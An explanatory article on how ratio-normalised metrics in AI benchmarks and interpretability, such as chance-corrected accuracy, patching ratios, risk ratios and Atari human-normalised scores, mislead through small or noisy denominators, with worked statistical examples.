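# Ratio-normalised metrics in AI evaluation and interpretability: how denominators mislead

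## What ratio-normalised metrics are and why evaluators use them

A ratio-normalised metric divides one quantity by another to put results from different tests, games or models on a common scale. A familiar example is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Researchers also report an agent's game score as a fraction of a human's, or the effect of one component of a model as a fraction of the whole model's effect. The denominator is the reference quantity, and changing it can reverse the conclusion readers draw from a score even when the measurement stays the same.

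*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one task, models match software vulnerabilities to their root causes. The scoring script could parse only two of the 1,000 responses from Gemma-4, an open-weight Google model, and both were correct. Because the script drops unparseable responses from the denominator, the score was 2/2, or 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure describes the model well, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardised prompts and answer extraction.

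Sometimes both denominators are reasonable. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and let them decline questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of the time. It was right on 61.8% of all questions and 72.4% of those it answered. When only answered questions count, it ranks above four models that scored higher on all questions, though the uncertainty intervals on the all-question scores overlap, so that order was never firm. A clinic that passes declined questions to a doctor has reason to prefer accuracy on answered questions, while one that needs an answer every time has reason to prefer accuracy on all questions.

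### Why raw scores do not average

Evaluators usually run several tests and want to summarise the results in a single number. Raw scores are usually unsuitable for this because different tests use different scales. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) ran learning and planning programs on more than 50 Atari 2600 games, each with its own points system. One planning method scored 290,700 on Asterix, 22,610 on Zaxxon, 12,860 on H.E.R.O., 5,132 on Seaquest and 100 on Boxing. Asterix supplies 88% of the sum of those five scores and Boxing 0.03%, so an average would mostly reflect performance on Asterix, and losing every Boxing match would barely change it.

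Converting every score to a percentage does not fully solve this. In *PoETa v2*, a benchmark of Portuguese-language tasks, Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025) give the example of a four-option test and an open-ended one. Random answers score 25% on the four-option test and almost 0% on the open-ended one, so a score of 25% is evidence of ability only on the open-ended test. A model with no ability would still average 12.5% across the two.

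To combine scores from different tasks, evaluators usually divide each raw score by a reference value for that task and then average the results. How well this works depends on the choice of references.

### Plain ratios and floor-ceiling ratios

Two forms of ratio cover nearly all the metrics in use. The plain ratio divides a measurement *s* by a reference *r* and subtracts nothing first:

plain ratio = *s* / *r*

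The floor-ceiling ratio uses two reference points, a floor *f* and a ceiling *c*:

floor-ceiling ratio = (*s* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

A measurement equal to the floor gives *s* = 0, and one equal to the ceiling gives *s* = 1. The score can also be below 0 or above 1, because the formula does not bound it.

The plain ratio depends on where the scale starts. Bellemare and colleagues tried dividing each agent's score by the absolute value of a random player's average score. In Boxing, the random player averaged −1 and the best learning agent 44, which gives a ratio of 44. If the game gave every player 100 extra points at the start, the same play would produce a ratio of 144/99, or about 1.5. The floor-ceiling ratio would not change, because a constant added to *s*, *f* and *c* cancels out. The plain ratio also becomes very large when the reference is close to zero. In their Freeway results, where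 random play earns almost nothing, scores of 10 to 20 points became ratios in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent had a ratio above 1.

A good floor and ceiling can correct a misleading raw score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's internal activity to test whether it carries information about some quantity. A probe's score, R², is the share of the variation in that quantity that the probe predicts. Garg trained models to pool the results of simulated scientific studies, then moved them to data in which sampling noise dominated. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a representation breaking down. However, the best score achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data held less information, while the score achievable from a few simple inputs rose from 0.01 to 0.09.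 With these as ceiling and floor, the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 of the available range before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it. Garg could compute both reference points exactly because the data came from a known formula, which is seldom the case with real data.

### Correcting accuracy for guessing

Multiple-choice tests give the most harmless floor-ceiling ratio. Let *b* be the accuracy that random picking would reach. With *b* as the floor and perfect accuracy as the ceiling, a raw accuracy *s* becomes

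(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The same expression follows if we suppose that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. However, the corrected score is only roughly the share of questions the model can answer. A model that can always rule out two wrong options out of four, but never gets further, will be right half the time and receive a corrected score of 0.33.

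Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public ranking of open models, gives the example of a four-option test, where *b* is 0.25 and a raw accuracy of 60% becomes 0.35/0.75, or 46.7%. On a two-option test, *b* is 0.5 and the same 60% becomes 0.10/0.50, or 20%.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. Accuracy is measured on a finite set of questions, and another draw of similar questions would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of this error. For an accuracy *s* on *N* independent questions, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), or 2.4 percentage points for 60% on 400 questions. Subtracting *b* doesn't change the standard error, because *b* is a known constant, but dividing by 1 − *b* multiplies it by 1/0.75 = 1.33 on the four-option test and by 1/0.5 = 2 on the two-option test. The corrected scores are therefore 46.7% with a standard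 error of 3.3 points, and 20% with a standard error of 4.9 points.

Within one test, the correction multiplies the gap between two models and the noise by the same factor, so a gap of two standard errors remains a gap of two standard errors. The correction matters when an average combines tests with different values of *b*. A raw gain of one point then counts as two points on a two-option test but one point on an open-ended test, and the noise of the two-option test is doubled too. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which announced the ranking's move to corrected scores, acknowledged that the change amounts to reweighting the benchmarks.

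Current benchmarks use the same correction but set *b* differently. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, sets *b* for each question according to its number of options. Epstein does the same for clinical questions with several answer fields, multiplying the chances of guessing each field correctly. For each question, the correction works like negative marking. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −*b*/(1 − *b*), which is −1/3 with four options and −1 with two. Models with equal raw accuracy can therefore get different corrected scores. In Epstein's results, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.8 Flash both score 53.3% raw, but 50.6% and 48.3% after correction, because they missed different questions.

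*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tests robot-control models on two-option tasks and rescales accuracy as (accuracy − 50)/50. It treats a raw accuracy within 1.96 × √(0.25/*N*) of one half as no different from guessing, where *N* is the number of trials. With 100 trials, that margin is 9.8 points of raw accuracy, or nearly 20 points on the rescaled measure.

The right value of *b* is less obvious when a test isn't plain multiple choice. If 70% of the answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a model that always says yes gets 70%, and a correction with *b* = 0.5 gives it a score of 40% even though it ignores the questions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) guards against this by setting *b* to the accuracy of the best constant answer for each task and input size. The problem appears in *FactoryBench* (2026), which asks models about sensor readings from industrial robots. On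 one of its question types, a simple non-AI baseline earned a corrected score of 37.2%, and the paper concedes that this could not happen if the assumed chance level were right. Every model's score on that group of questions is therefore inflated to some extent.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with scores below chance. *FactoryBench* keeps them, so two of its six language models score slightly below zero on the first of its four levels, which asks about the machine's current state. Hugging Face sets them to zero, which can change which model ranks first. In an example from its announcement, model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages put A ahead, 26 to 25. With negative scores set to zero, the corrected averages are 2 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. If negative scores are kept, B's two-option result is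 −20 and its average is −5, so A ranks first again. Setting negative scores to zero also means that a model that picks at random averages above zero. On 100 two-option questions, its corrected score has a standard error of 10 points, so its expected score is about 4 once negative scores are set to zero.

Dividing a second time causes more trouble. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) compared collections of training text by training a small model on each and averaging its corrected scores. The paper's new Hindi collection raised the average from 0.080 to 0.089, and its new Turkish one from 0.194 to 0.203. The gain is 0.009 in both languages, but relative to the older collection it is 11.6% for Hindi and 4.8% for Turkish. Subtracting the chance level had left a small number, which then became the denominator of a plain ratio.

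### Terms for measurements inside a model

Many ratio metrics come from interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its output. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers into new ones, and these internal numbers are called activations.

After the last layer, the model produces one number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to sum to 1 turns them into probabilities. The logit difference between a right and a wrong answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 means the right answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one, 0 means they are equally likely, and a negative value means the wrong answer is more likely. Cross-entropy loss measures prediction over a whole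 text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the output changes. They replace part of the activations with zeros, an average, or the activations from another input. Activation patching is more targeted and needs a matched pair of inputs. The clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", elicits the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", so "Paris" is no longer the right continuation. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, copies in the activations of one layer or component from the clean run, and checks how far the answer moves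 back towards "Paris".

Researchers commonly report the result as a floor-ceiling ratio, with the corrupted run as the floor and the clean run as the ceiling. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the patch has restored (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or half, of the effect. This denominator is measured and varies between prompt pairs, unlike 1 − *b*.

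*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, also uses a plain ratio. For each query, it divides the effect of patching only the changed top of a bar by the effect of patching the whole bar. It excludes queries whose whole-bar effect is below a minimum size, and it gives the median alongside the mean because a few ratios can be unusually large.

### Where the reference comes from

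A reference quantity may be set by the format of a test, measured in an experiment that has its own errors, or chosen from several defensible candidates. Most of the metrics below use a reference that someone chose and then measured.

| Metric | What it measures | Reference quantity (denominator) | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | Accuracy above chance | Perfect accuracy minus chance | Fixed by the test format, in simple cases |
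| Human-normalised score | Agent's game score above random play | Human's score above random play | Chosen (which human), then measured |
| Normalised patching effect | Change in logit difference after a patch | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | Measured for each prompt pair |
| Faithfulness | Behaviour that a selected part of the model reproduces | Behaviour of the full model | Measured, with a chosen form of ablation |
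| Loss recovered | Damage avoided by using a reconstruction of the activations | Damage done by ablating them | Measured, with a chosen form of ablation |
| Speed-up | Speed of a new program | Speed of a baseline program | Chosen, then measured |
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Gain of a strong model over its weak supervisor | Gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling | Measured at both ends |
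| Score relative to a noise ceiling | Model's score on noisy data | Best score any model could reach on those data | Estimated from noisy data |
| Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), the score of the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 | AI's efficiency (1 / its number of actions) | Human's efficiency (1 / the human's number of actions), with the ratio then squared | Chosen (which human), then measured |

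## What a small denominator does to noise, bias and rankings

Most of the reference values in the table above are measurements, so dividing by them carries their sampling errors into the score. The effect is mild and follows a simple formula when the denominator is large compared with its error, but near zero the formula fails and the average ratio may not exist. Small denominators also distort rankings, because the items with the most extreme ratios tend to be those with the smallest denominators.

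### How errors combine in a ratio

Let *R* = *N*/*D*. If *N* changes by a small amount d*N* and *D* by d*D*, then *R* changes by about

d*R* ≈ d*N*/*D* − *N* d*D*/*D*²

Dividing both sides by *R* gives

d*R*/*R* ≈ d*N*/*N* − d*D*/*D*

The relative error of the ratio is therefore the relative error of the numerator minus that of the denominator. Squaring this and averaging over many repeated measurements turns the changes into standard errors (SE). If the errors in *N* and *D* are independent, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

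(SE(*R*)/*R*)² ≈ (SE(*N*)/*N*)² + (SE(*D*)/*D*)²

For the table, suppose *N* is 1.0, *N* and *D* each have a standard error of 0.5, and the errors are normally distributed.

| *D* | *R* | Relative error of *N* | Relative error of *D* | SE of *R* from the formula | Chance of measuring a negative *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 5% | 0.05 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.003% |
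| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 2.24 (not valid) | 16% |

Reducing *D* from 10 to 2 makes the ratio's error more than five times larger, mainly because the ratio itself is five times larger. The formula does not apply reliably at *D* = 0.5, because it assumes that the error in *D* is small compared with *D*. Here the two are equal, so one measurement in six would give *D* the wrong sign.

Some researchers ignore the denominator's error and divide the numerator's standard error by *D*. In the example, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.28 at *D* = 2. Franz (2007) tested this shortcut in simulations in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists. When the denominator was relatively noisier than the numerator, the intervals missed the true ratio far too often, even if the denominator was well away from zero.

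Errors in *N* and *D* can also be correlated, for example when an unusually hard set of questions lowers both a model's score and the reference score. The right-hand side of the formula then gains a third term, −2 Cov(*N*, *D*)/(*ND*), where Cov is the covariance of the two errors. A worked example in *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) has a numerator of 30.5 with a standard deviation of 5, a denominator of 32 with a standard deviation of 4, and a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives the ratio an error of 0.094 with the third term and 0.196 without it. Marsaglia's more exact approximation gives 0.096, so ignoring the correlation roughly doubles the estimated error here.

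Floor-ceiling ratios have the same weakness when the floor and ceiling are close together. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had language models play a signalling game in which the model knows a hidden pair of objects and picks one description from a short menu as a hint. Huynh first scored each choice on a scale between two reference strategies, choosing the best description of the pair and choosing the hint that best singles it out. The gap between the two averaged 0.309 but was much smaller on some items. Scores fell between −1 and −4 on a scale meant to run roughly from 0 to 1, and Huynh switched to reporting the numerator without dividing it by the gap. Random choice would have scored about −0.75, so a negative value alone did not indicate an error.

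### Why the average ratio is too high, or does not exist

Even a modest error in *D* pushes the average of 1/*D* upwards. If the true *D* is 2 and measurements come out at 1.5 or 2.5 equally often, 1/*D* is 0.667 or 0.400. Its average is 0.533, although the true value is 0.500. Measuring *D* too low by 0.5 adds more to the ratio than measuring it too high by 0.5 takes away. For small errors, the average is approximately

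(1/*D*) × (1 + (SE(*D*)/*D*)²)

When *D* has a standard error of 0.5, the estimate of 1/*D* is biased upward by 0.25% at *D* = 10 and by about 6% at *D* = 2. If the error in *N* is independent of the error in *D*, *N*/*D* has the same relative bias. Franz notes that the corrections statisticians have proposed do little better in practice than the uncorrected ratio. A larger sample helps more, because it reduces SE(*D*).

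If the measured *D* has a normal distribution, the ratio has no finite average, however far the true *D* is from zero. The measured *D* is about a tenth as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1/*D* is about ten times larger there, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average of 1/*D*. There are infinitely many such ranges approaching zero, so their total is infinite. The ranges below zero add up to minus infinity, and the two totals do not cancel to any definite value.

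The practical effect depends on how much each range adds. In the example, each range adds about 0.0006 when the true *D* is 2, so a researcher could average thousands of ratios without noticing a problem. When the true *D* is 0.5, each range adds about 1.1, and the average depends heavily on the measurement closest to zero. Collecting more ratios may not help. Franz gives the extreme case in which *N* and *D* are independent and both have a true value of zero. The ratio then follows the Cauchy distribution, for which the mean of a thousand draws is as variable as a single draw.

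Work on the full distribution of such a ratio goes back at least to E. C. Fieller's *The distribution of the index in a normal bivariate population* (1932), which Galeone and Pollastri cite. Marsaglia's first paper on the subject, in 1965, showed that any ratio of two normal variables can be shifted and rescaled to the form (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *y*), where *x* and *y* are independent standard normal variables. D. V. Hinkley objected in 1969 that the original ratio has five parameters and the reduced form only four. Marsaglia replied that multiplying the numerator and denominator by 3 leaves the ratio unchanged, so counting parameters doesn't refute the reduction. Hinkley published a correction in 1970.

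When the errors are independent, *a* and *b* are *N* and *D*, each divided by its own standard error. In the running example *a* is 2, while *b* is 20, 4 or 1. Marsaglia finds the ratio close to normal when *a* is below about 2.26 and *b* is above 4, so *D* = 10 meets both conditions and *D* = 2 is on the boundary. For *D* = 0.5, his density formula gives a lopsided curve with two peaks. The most likely measured ratio is about 0.95, less than half the true value of 2, and there is a much lower peak near −1.7. About 66% of measured ratios fall below the true value, including the 17% that are negative, but a few are so large that they can pull an average far above it.

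Rankings also reverse when the denominator changes sign. Suppose two models gain 1 and 3 points over a baseline, and the reference gain is 0.1. Their ratios are 10 and 30. If the reference gain were −0.1, the ratios would be −10 and −30, and the better model would rank second. The two reference gains differ by only 0.2, which may be well within the reference's error.

### Fieller's confidence set

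A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the error formula above, so it fails when that formula does. In *Some Problems in Interval Estimation* (1954) and other papers, Fieller described a method that avoids this problem. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) restates his definition, and Franz derives it. When the errors are independent and of known size, the steps are as follows.

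1. Pick a candidate value *r* for the true ratio. If *r* is correct, the true *N* equals *r* times the true *D*, so the quantity *N* − *rD* is zero on average.
2. Work out the standard error of that quantity, which is √(SE(*N*)² + *r*² SE(*D*)²). It is a difference of two normal variables, so it is normal too, and no division has taken place.
3. Keep *r* if *N* − *rD* is within 1.96 of these standard errors from zero.
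4. Repeat for every possible *r*. The values that remain form the confidence set.

Squaring the condition in step 3 gives a quadratic inequality in *r*:

(*D*² − 1.96² SE(*D*)²) *r*² − 2*ND* *r* + (*N*² − 1.96² SE(*N*)²) ≤ 0

The shape of the set depends on the coefficient of *r*², which is positive when *D* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, that is, significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The parabola then opens upwards and the inequality holds between its two roots, so the set is an ordinary interval. For *D* = 10 the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.200, almost the same as the usual recipe gives. For *D* = 2 it runs from 0.01 to 1.31, while the usual recipe gives −0.05 to 1.05. Fieller's interval extends further upwards because the true *D* could well be closer to 1 than to 2.

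For *D* = 0.5 the coefficient is 0.25 − 0.96 = −0.71. The parabola opens downwards, so the inequality holds outside the roots, and the set contains every value below −1.45 and every value above 0.04. The set extends in both directions because the true *D* could be a tiny positive number, which would make the ratio huge, or a tiny negative one, which would make it hugely negative. The data rule out only the values between the roots, which include zero because *N* is just significantly different from zero. If *N* were also 0.5, the measured ratio would be 1, but the quadratic would have no real roots and the 95% set would contain every number.

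Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang (1987), which implies that any method that always produces finite confidence limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. When the true *D* is close enough to zero, the data look almost the same as if *D* were exactly zero, yet the true ratio can be larger than any limit the method would produce. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) discusses the same obstacle for intervals meant to hold at a fixed sample size. If nothing keeps the denominator's true mean away from zero, no informative interval exists at any confidence level. A known lower bound on the mean makes finite intervals possible, but only up to a certain confidence level.

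The theorem also applies to the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes limits from the spread of the resulting ratios, so the limits are always finite. In Franz's simulations, the standard bootstrap was accurate when the denominator was clearly different from zero and unreliable otherwise. A version Hwang proposed in 1995 resamples the standardised value of *N* − *rD* instead, so it can return an unbounded set.

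The method used to compute a ratio's confidence interval can change the conclusion. Franz recalculated four ratios from a published study. For one of them, whose denominator was only just significantly different from zero, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10. Reporting a ratio only when its confidence set is bounded does not solve the problem, because the confidence level among the reported ratios can then be arbitrarily low.

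### Ranking by a ratio

Sorting by a noisy ratio brings items with small denominators to the top. Suppose 200 items all have a true ratio of 0.5. Half of them have *N* = 5 and *D* = 10, and the other half have *N* = 1 and *D* = 2. Every measurement of *N* and *D* again has a standard error of 0.5. An item with the small denominator has a 21% chance of a measured ratio above 0.75, compared with 0.003% for one with the large denominator. The top 20 will almost certainly all have small denominators, although all 200 items have the same true ratio. Small denominators also dominate the bottom of the list, because 17% of those items fall below 0.25 and practically none of the others do.

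Sorting also favours items whose denominators came out too low by chance. Among the small-denominator items with ratios above 0.75, the measured *D* averages about 1.6, although the true value is 2. Measuring them again would bring their ratios back down to around 0.5. The same selection can affect per-example faithfulness scores, which divide by a behaviour that may be weak on a given prompt.

A common way of scoring multiple-choice answers builds in a similar preference. An evaluator can compare the probabilities that a language model gives to the answer options, without asking it to write anything. Some evaluators then correct each option for how likely it was in the first place:

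score = log P(option given prompt) − log P(option given neutral prompt)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores an answer option by the logarithm of a ratio, which is the option's probability under the real prompt divided by its probability under a neutral prompt that leaves out the content of the question. Suppose option A has a probability of 0.20 under the neutral prompt and 0.60 under the real one, while option B goes from 0.001 to 0.01. A's ratio is 3 and B's is 10, so B scores higher even though the model gives A 60 times the probability under the real prompt. A's ratio can't exceed 5, because no probability can exceed 1, so B scores higher whenever its probability under the real prompt is above 0.005, however likely A is.

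Rare options also have noisier scores. Rewording the neutral prompt might raise an option's probability by 0.001. That lowers the option's score by 0.69 if its probability started at 0.001, but by only 0.005 if it started at 0.20.

There is still a good case for the correction. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that raw probability is a poor guide because different wordings of the same answer compete. If a model assigns a high probability to the answer being a sofa, that probability is split among "sofa", "couch" and "settee". If only "settee" is among the options, it may score lower than a worse answer with a more common name. Dividing by the neutral probability removes the penalty for rare wording. By Bayes' rule, the corrected score also ranks options by how probable each would make the question, which is the right ranking if all the options should have equal prior probability.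 But when the model's prior reflects real knowledge, such as that one diagnosis is far more common than another, the correction discards that knowledge.

Differences in option length are another reason to correct the scores. In Huynh's game, the option "moves" was one token and "stays still" was three. Adding up log-probabilities favours the shorter option because each extra token lowers the total. Averaging per token avoids this but, as Huynh points out, favours predictable wording instead. Huynh's first neutral prompt was unsuitable because it left out the list of options, and the probability a model gives to an option depends on which others are listed.

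Huynh scored every choice in three ways, with PMI, the plain sum and the per-token average, and found that the rules agreed on the chosen option only about 58% to 63% of the time. The main analysis measured how well each model's hints singled out the hidden pair on 125 items, where random choice would score 0.459. Under PMI, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.472, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and ranked sixth of seven models. Under the plain sum it scored 0.598, which is clearly better than guessing and level with the second-placed model. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, came first under all three rules. The comparison does not separate the effect of rare wording from that of length, so it does not establish which rule is right.

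### A trial with nine successes

AI developers and governments want to know how much language models help novices learn laboratory skills that could be misused. A natural measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with a model divided by the success rate without one. If few novices succeed without a model, the denominator is small.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

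The risk ratio is (4/77)/(5/76) = 0.79. Its logarithm has a standard error of √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on the log scale and converts back, which gives 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues report 0.24 to 2.62, using Koopman's method for ratios of proportions. Fieller's method gives 0.04 to 5.6, but the normal approximation behind it is poor with so few successes. Fieller's interval is also close to becoming unbounded, because the denominator, the internet group's success rate, is only 2.3 standard errors from zero.

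In percentage points, the difference is −1.4, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio's interval runs from a fall of three quarters to more than a doubling, while the difference's interval limits any gain to about 7 points. The two upper limits are consistent because the highest plausible ratios go with a true success rate in the internet group well below the observed 6.6%, where even a large ratio means a small gain. If the true rate were 6.6%, a ratio of 2.62 would mean a gain of 10.7 points.

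With nine successes in total, one person's result can change the risk ratio a great deal. If six people in the internet group had succeeded instead of five, the ratio would be 0.66. With four it would be 0.99, and with three it would be 1.32. The corresponding differences are −2.7, −0.1 and +1.2 percentage points.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models did not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They estimated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

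The individual task results show how a ratio favours small denominators. The success rates below follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 |
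| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 |

RNA quantification has the highest ratio, but cell culture has the largest difference. In RNA quantification, five people succeeded in one group and eight in the other, so a difference of three people was enough to rank it first by ratio. No task showed a statistically significant difference, though cell culture came close (*P* = 0.059).

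The trial's most quotable figure, a roughly 1.4-fold increase in success per task, comes from an analysis the researchers added after the planned ones. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to every participant's success or failure on all five tasks. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and gives each task its own effect, but pulls those effects towards a common average, most strongly where there is little data. This pull moderates the extreme ratios that small denominators produce. The researchers chose the model from four candidates by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting, but it did only slightly better than a version without the pull.

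They then used the fitted model to predict success rates for hypothetical new participants on a new task of the same kind, and divided the rate with language models by the rate without them. The ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 does not contradict the 0.79, because the 1.42 is a prediction for a typical single task based on data from all five, while the 0.79 compares only the nine people who finished the whole sequence. A ratio of 1.42 would add about 3 percentage points to a success rate of 6.6%, and about 23 points to one of 55.3%.

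## Averaging normalised scores across tasks

How evaluators combine ratios from different tasks determines how much each task counts and can change the result even when every score is exact.

### Mean of ratios and ratio of totals

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks. On task *i* a system's measurement is *N*ᵢ, the reference is *D*ᵢ and the ratio is *R*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ. The mean of ratios is

(1/*n*) Σ *N*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ

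One extra raw point on task *i* raises this average by 1/(*nD*ᵢ), so points are worth most on tasks with small references. The ratio of totals is

Σ*N*ᵢ / Σ*D*ᵢ = Σ (*D*ᵢ/Σ*D*) × *R*ᵢ

Every raw point now has the same value, but each task's ratio has a weight proportional to its reference.

If a system scores 3 and 90 on two tasks with reference scores of 1 and 100, its ratios are 3.0 and 0.9. The mean of these ratios is 1.95, but the ratio of totals is 93/101, or 0.92. The system is therefore nearly twice as good as the reference by the first summary and slightly worse by the second. One more point on the first task raises the mean of ratios by 0.5, while one more point on the second raises it by only 0.005. In the ratio of totals, the first task has just 1% of the weight.

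Because *N*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ*D*ᵢ, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, the two summaries differ by a simple term:

ratio of totals = mean of ratios + Cov(*R*, *D*) / (average *D*)

The mean of ratios and the ratio of means agree when the ratios are uncorrelated with the reference scores. The mean of ratios is higher when a system's ratios tend to be larger on tasks with small reference scores.

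The ratio of totals suits tasks that share a unit, such as seconds or dollars, when the total is what matters. The mean of ratios suits tasks that should count equally, provided that a ratio of 2 means about the same thing on all of them. Points in different Atari games have no common unit, so researchers average the ratios, and how meaningful that average is depends on how comparable the ratios are across games.

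### The Atari human-normalised score

The human-normalised score is the floor-ceiling ratio with random play as the floor and a human's score as the ceiling. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (Brittain, Bertram and colleagues, 2019) lists reference scores for 55 games, including these three.

| Game | Random | Human | Human minus random | Worth of one game point (percentage points) | Effect of one game point on a 57-game mean (percentage points) |
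|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 2.2 | 45 | 0.80 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 0.15 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 0.0014 | 0.000025 |

One more point in Double Dunk raises the mean as much as about 31,600 more points in Private Eye. A perfect Double Dunk score of 24 is 42.6/2.2, or 1,936% of human performance, and adds 34 percentage points to a 57-game mean. The gap between the human and random scores is so small that rounding changes the result. If the random score were −18.55, which also rounds to −18.6, each game point would add 47 percentage points to the normalised score instead of 45, and a perfect score would be 1,979%.

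Double Dunk is a basketball game in which the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so the human in the table lost heavily. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat all their learning agents in this game, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. With the reference scores above, a score of 0 is 845% of human performance.

Video Pinball is a worse case than Double Dunk. Brittain and colleagues compared PER, an established method for choosing which past experiences a game-playing program should learn from again, with PSER, their extension of it. PSER had a mean human-normalised score of 832% and PER 607%. In Video Pinball, the human beat random play by only 1,411 points, while PSER scored 340,563 points, which gave it a human-normalised score of 22,984%. That game accounts for half of PSER's mean. Without it, the means are 422% and 335%, and PSER's lead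 falls from 225 percentage points to 87.

*The Reactor* (Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) describes the same concentration across many algorithms. In its analysis, ten high-scoring games, including Double Dunk and Video Pinball, can explain more than half of the variance between algorithms. Comparing algorithms by their mean score over 57 games therefore largely compares them on those ten.

### What each repair discards

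The table summarises the same 55 games using some of the other methods researchers have proposed. Brittain and colleagues report the mean and the median, and the other figures are calculated from their raw scores.

| Summary of the 55 games | PSER | PER | PSER's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 832% | 607% | 37% |
| Ratio of totals | 331% | 261% | 27% |
| Median | 109% | 88% | 24% |
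| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 72% | 67% | 7% |
| Interquartile mean | 159% | 100% | 59% |
| Mean of logarithms, converted back | 108% | 82% | 33% |

PSER leads every time, but by anywhere from 7% to 59%. Each agent had only one training run per game, so the scores don't show how much of any lead would remain in a second run.

**The median** is the middle score after sorting. Among PSER's 55 scores, Tutankham's 109% is the middle one. The median resists outliers because a change in another game's score doesn't affect it unless that score crosses the middle. Bellemare and colleagues compared five ways of describing the screen or memory to a learning agent, and normalised the scores by the range that 37 simple baseline agents achieved. In Zaxxon, the best baseline scored about 2 points and an agent called LSH scored 3,365. That game alone made LSH look far superior on average, although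 in paired tests it did significantly better than another agent, BASS, on 17 games and significantly worse on 36.

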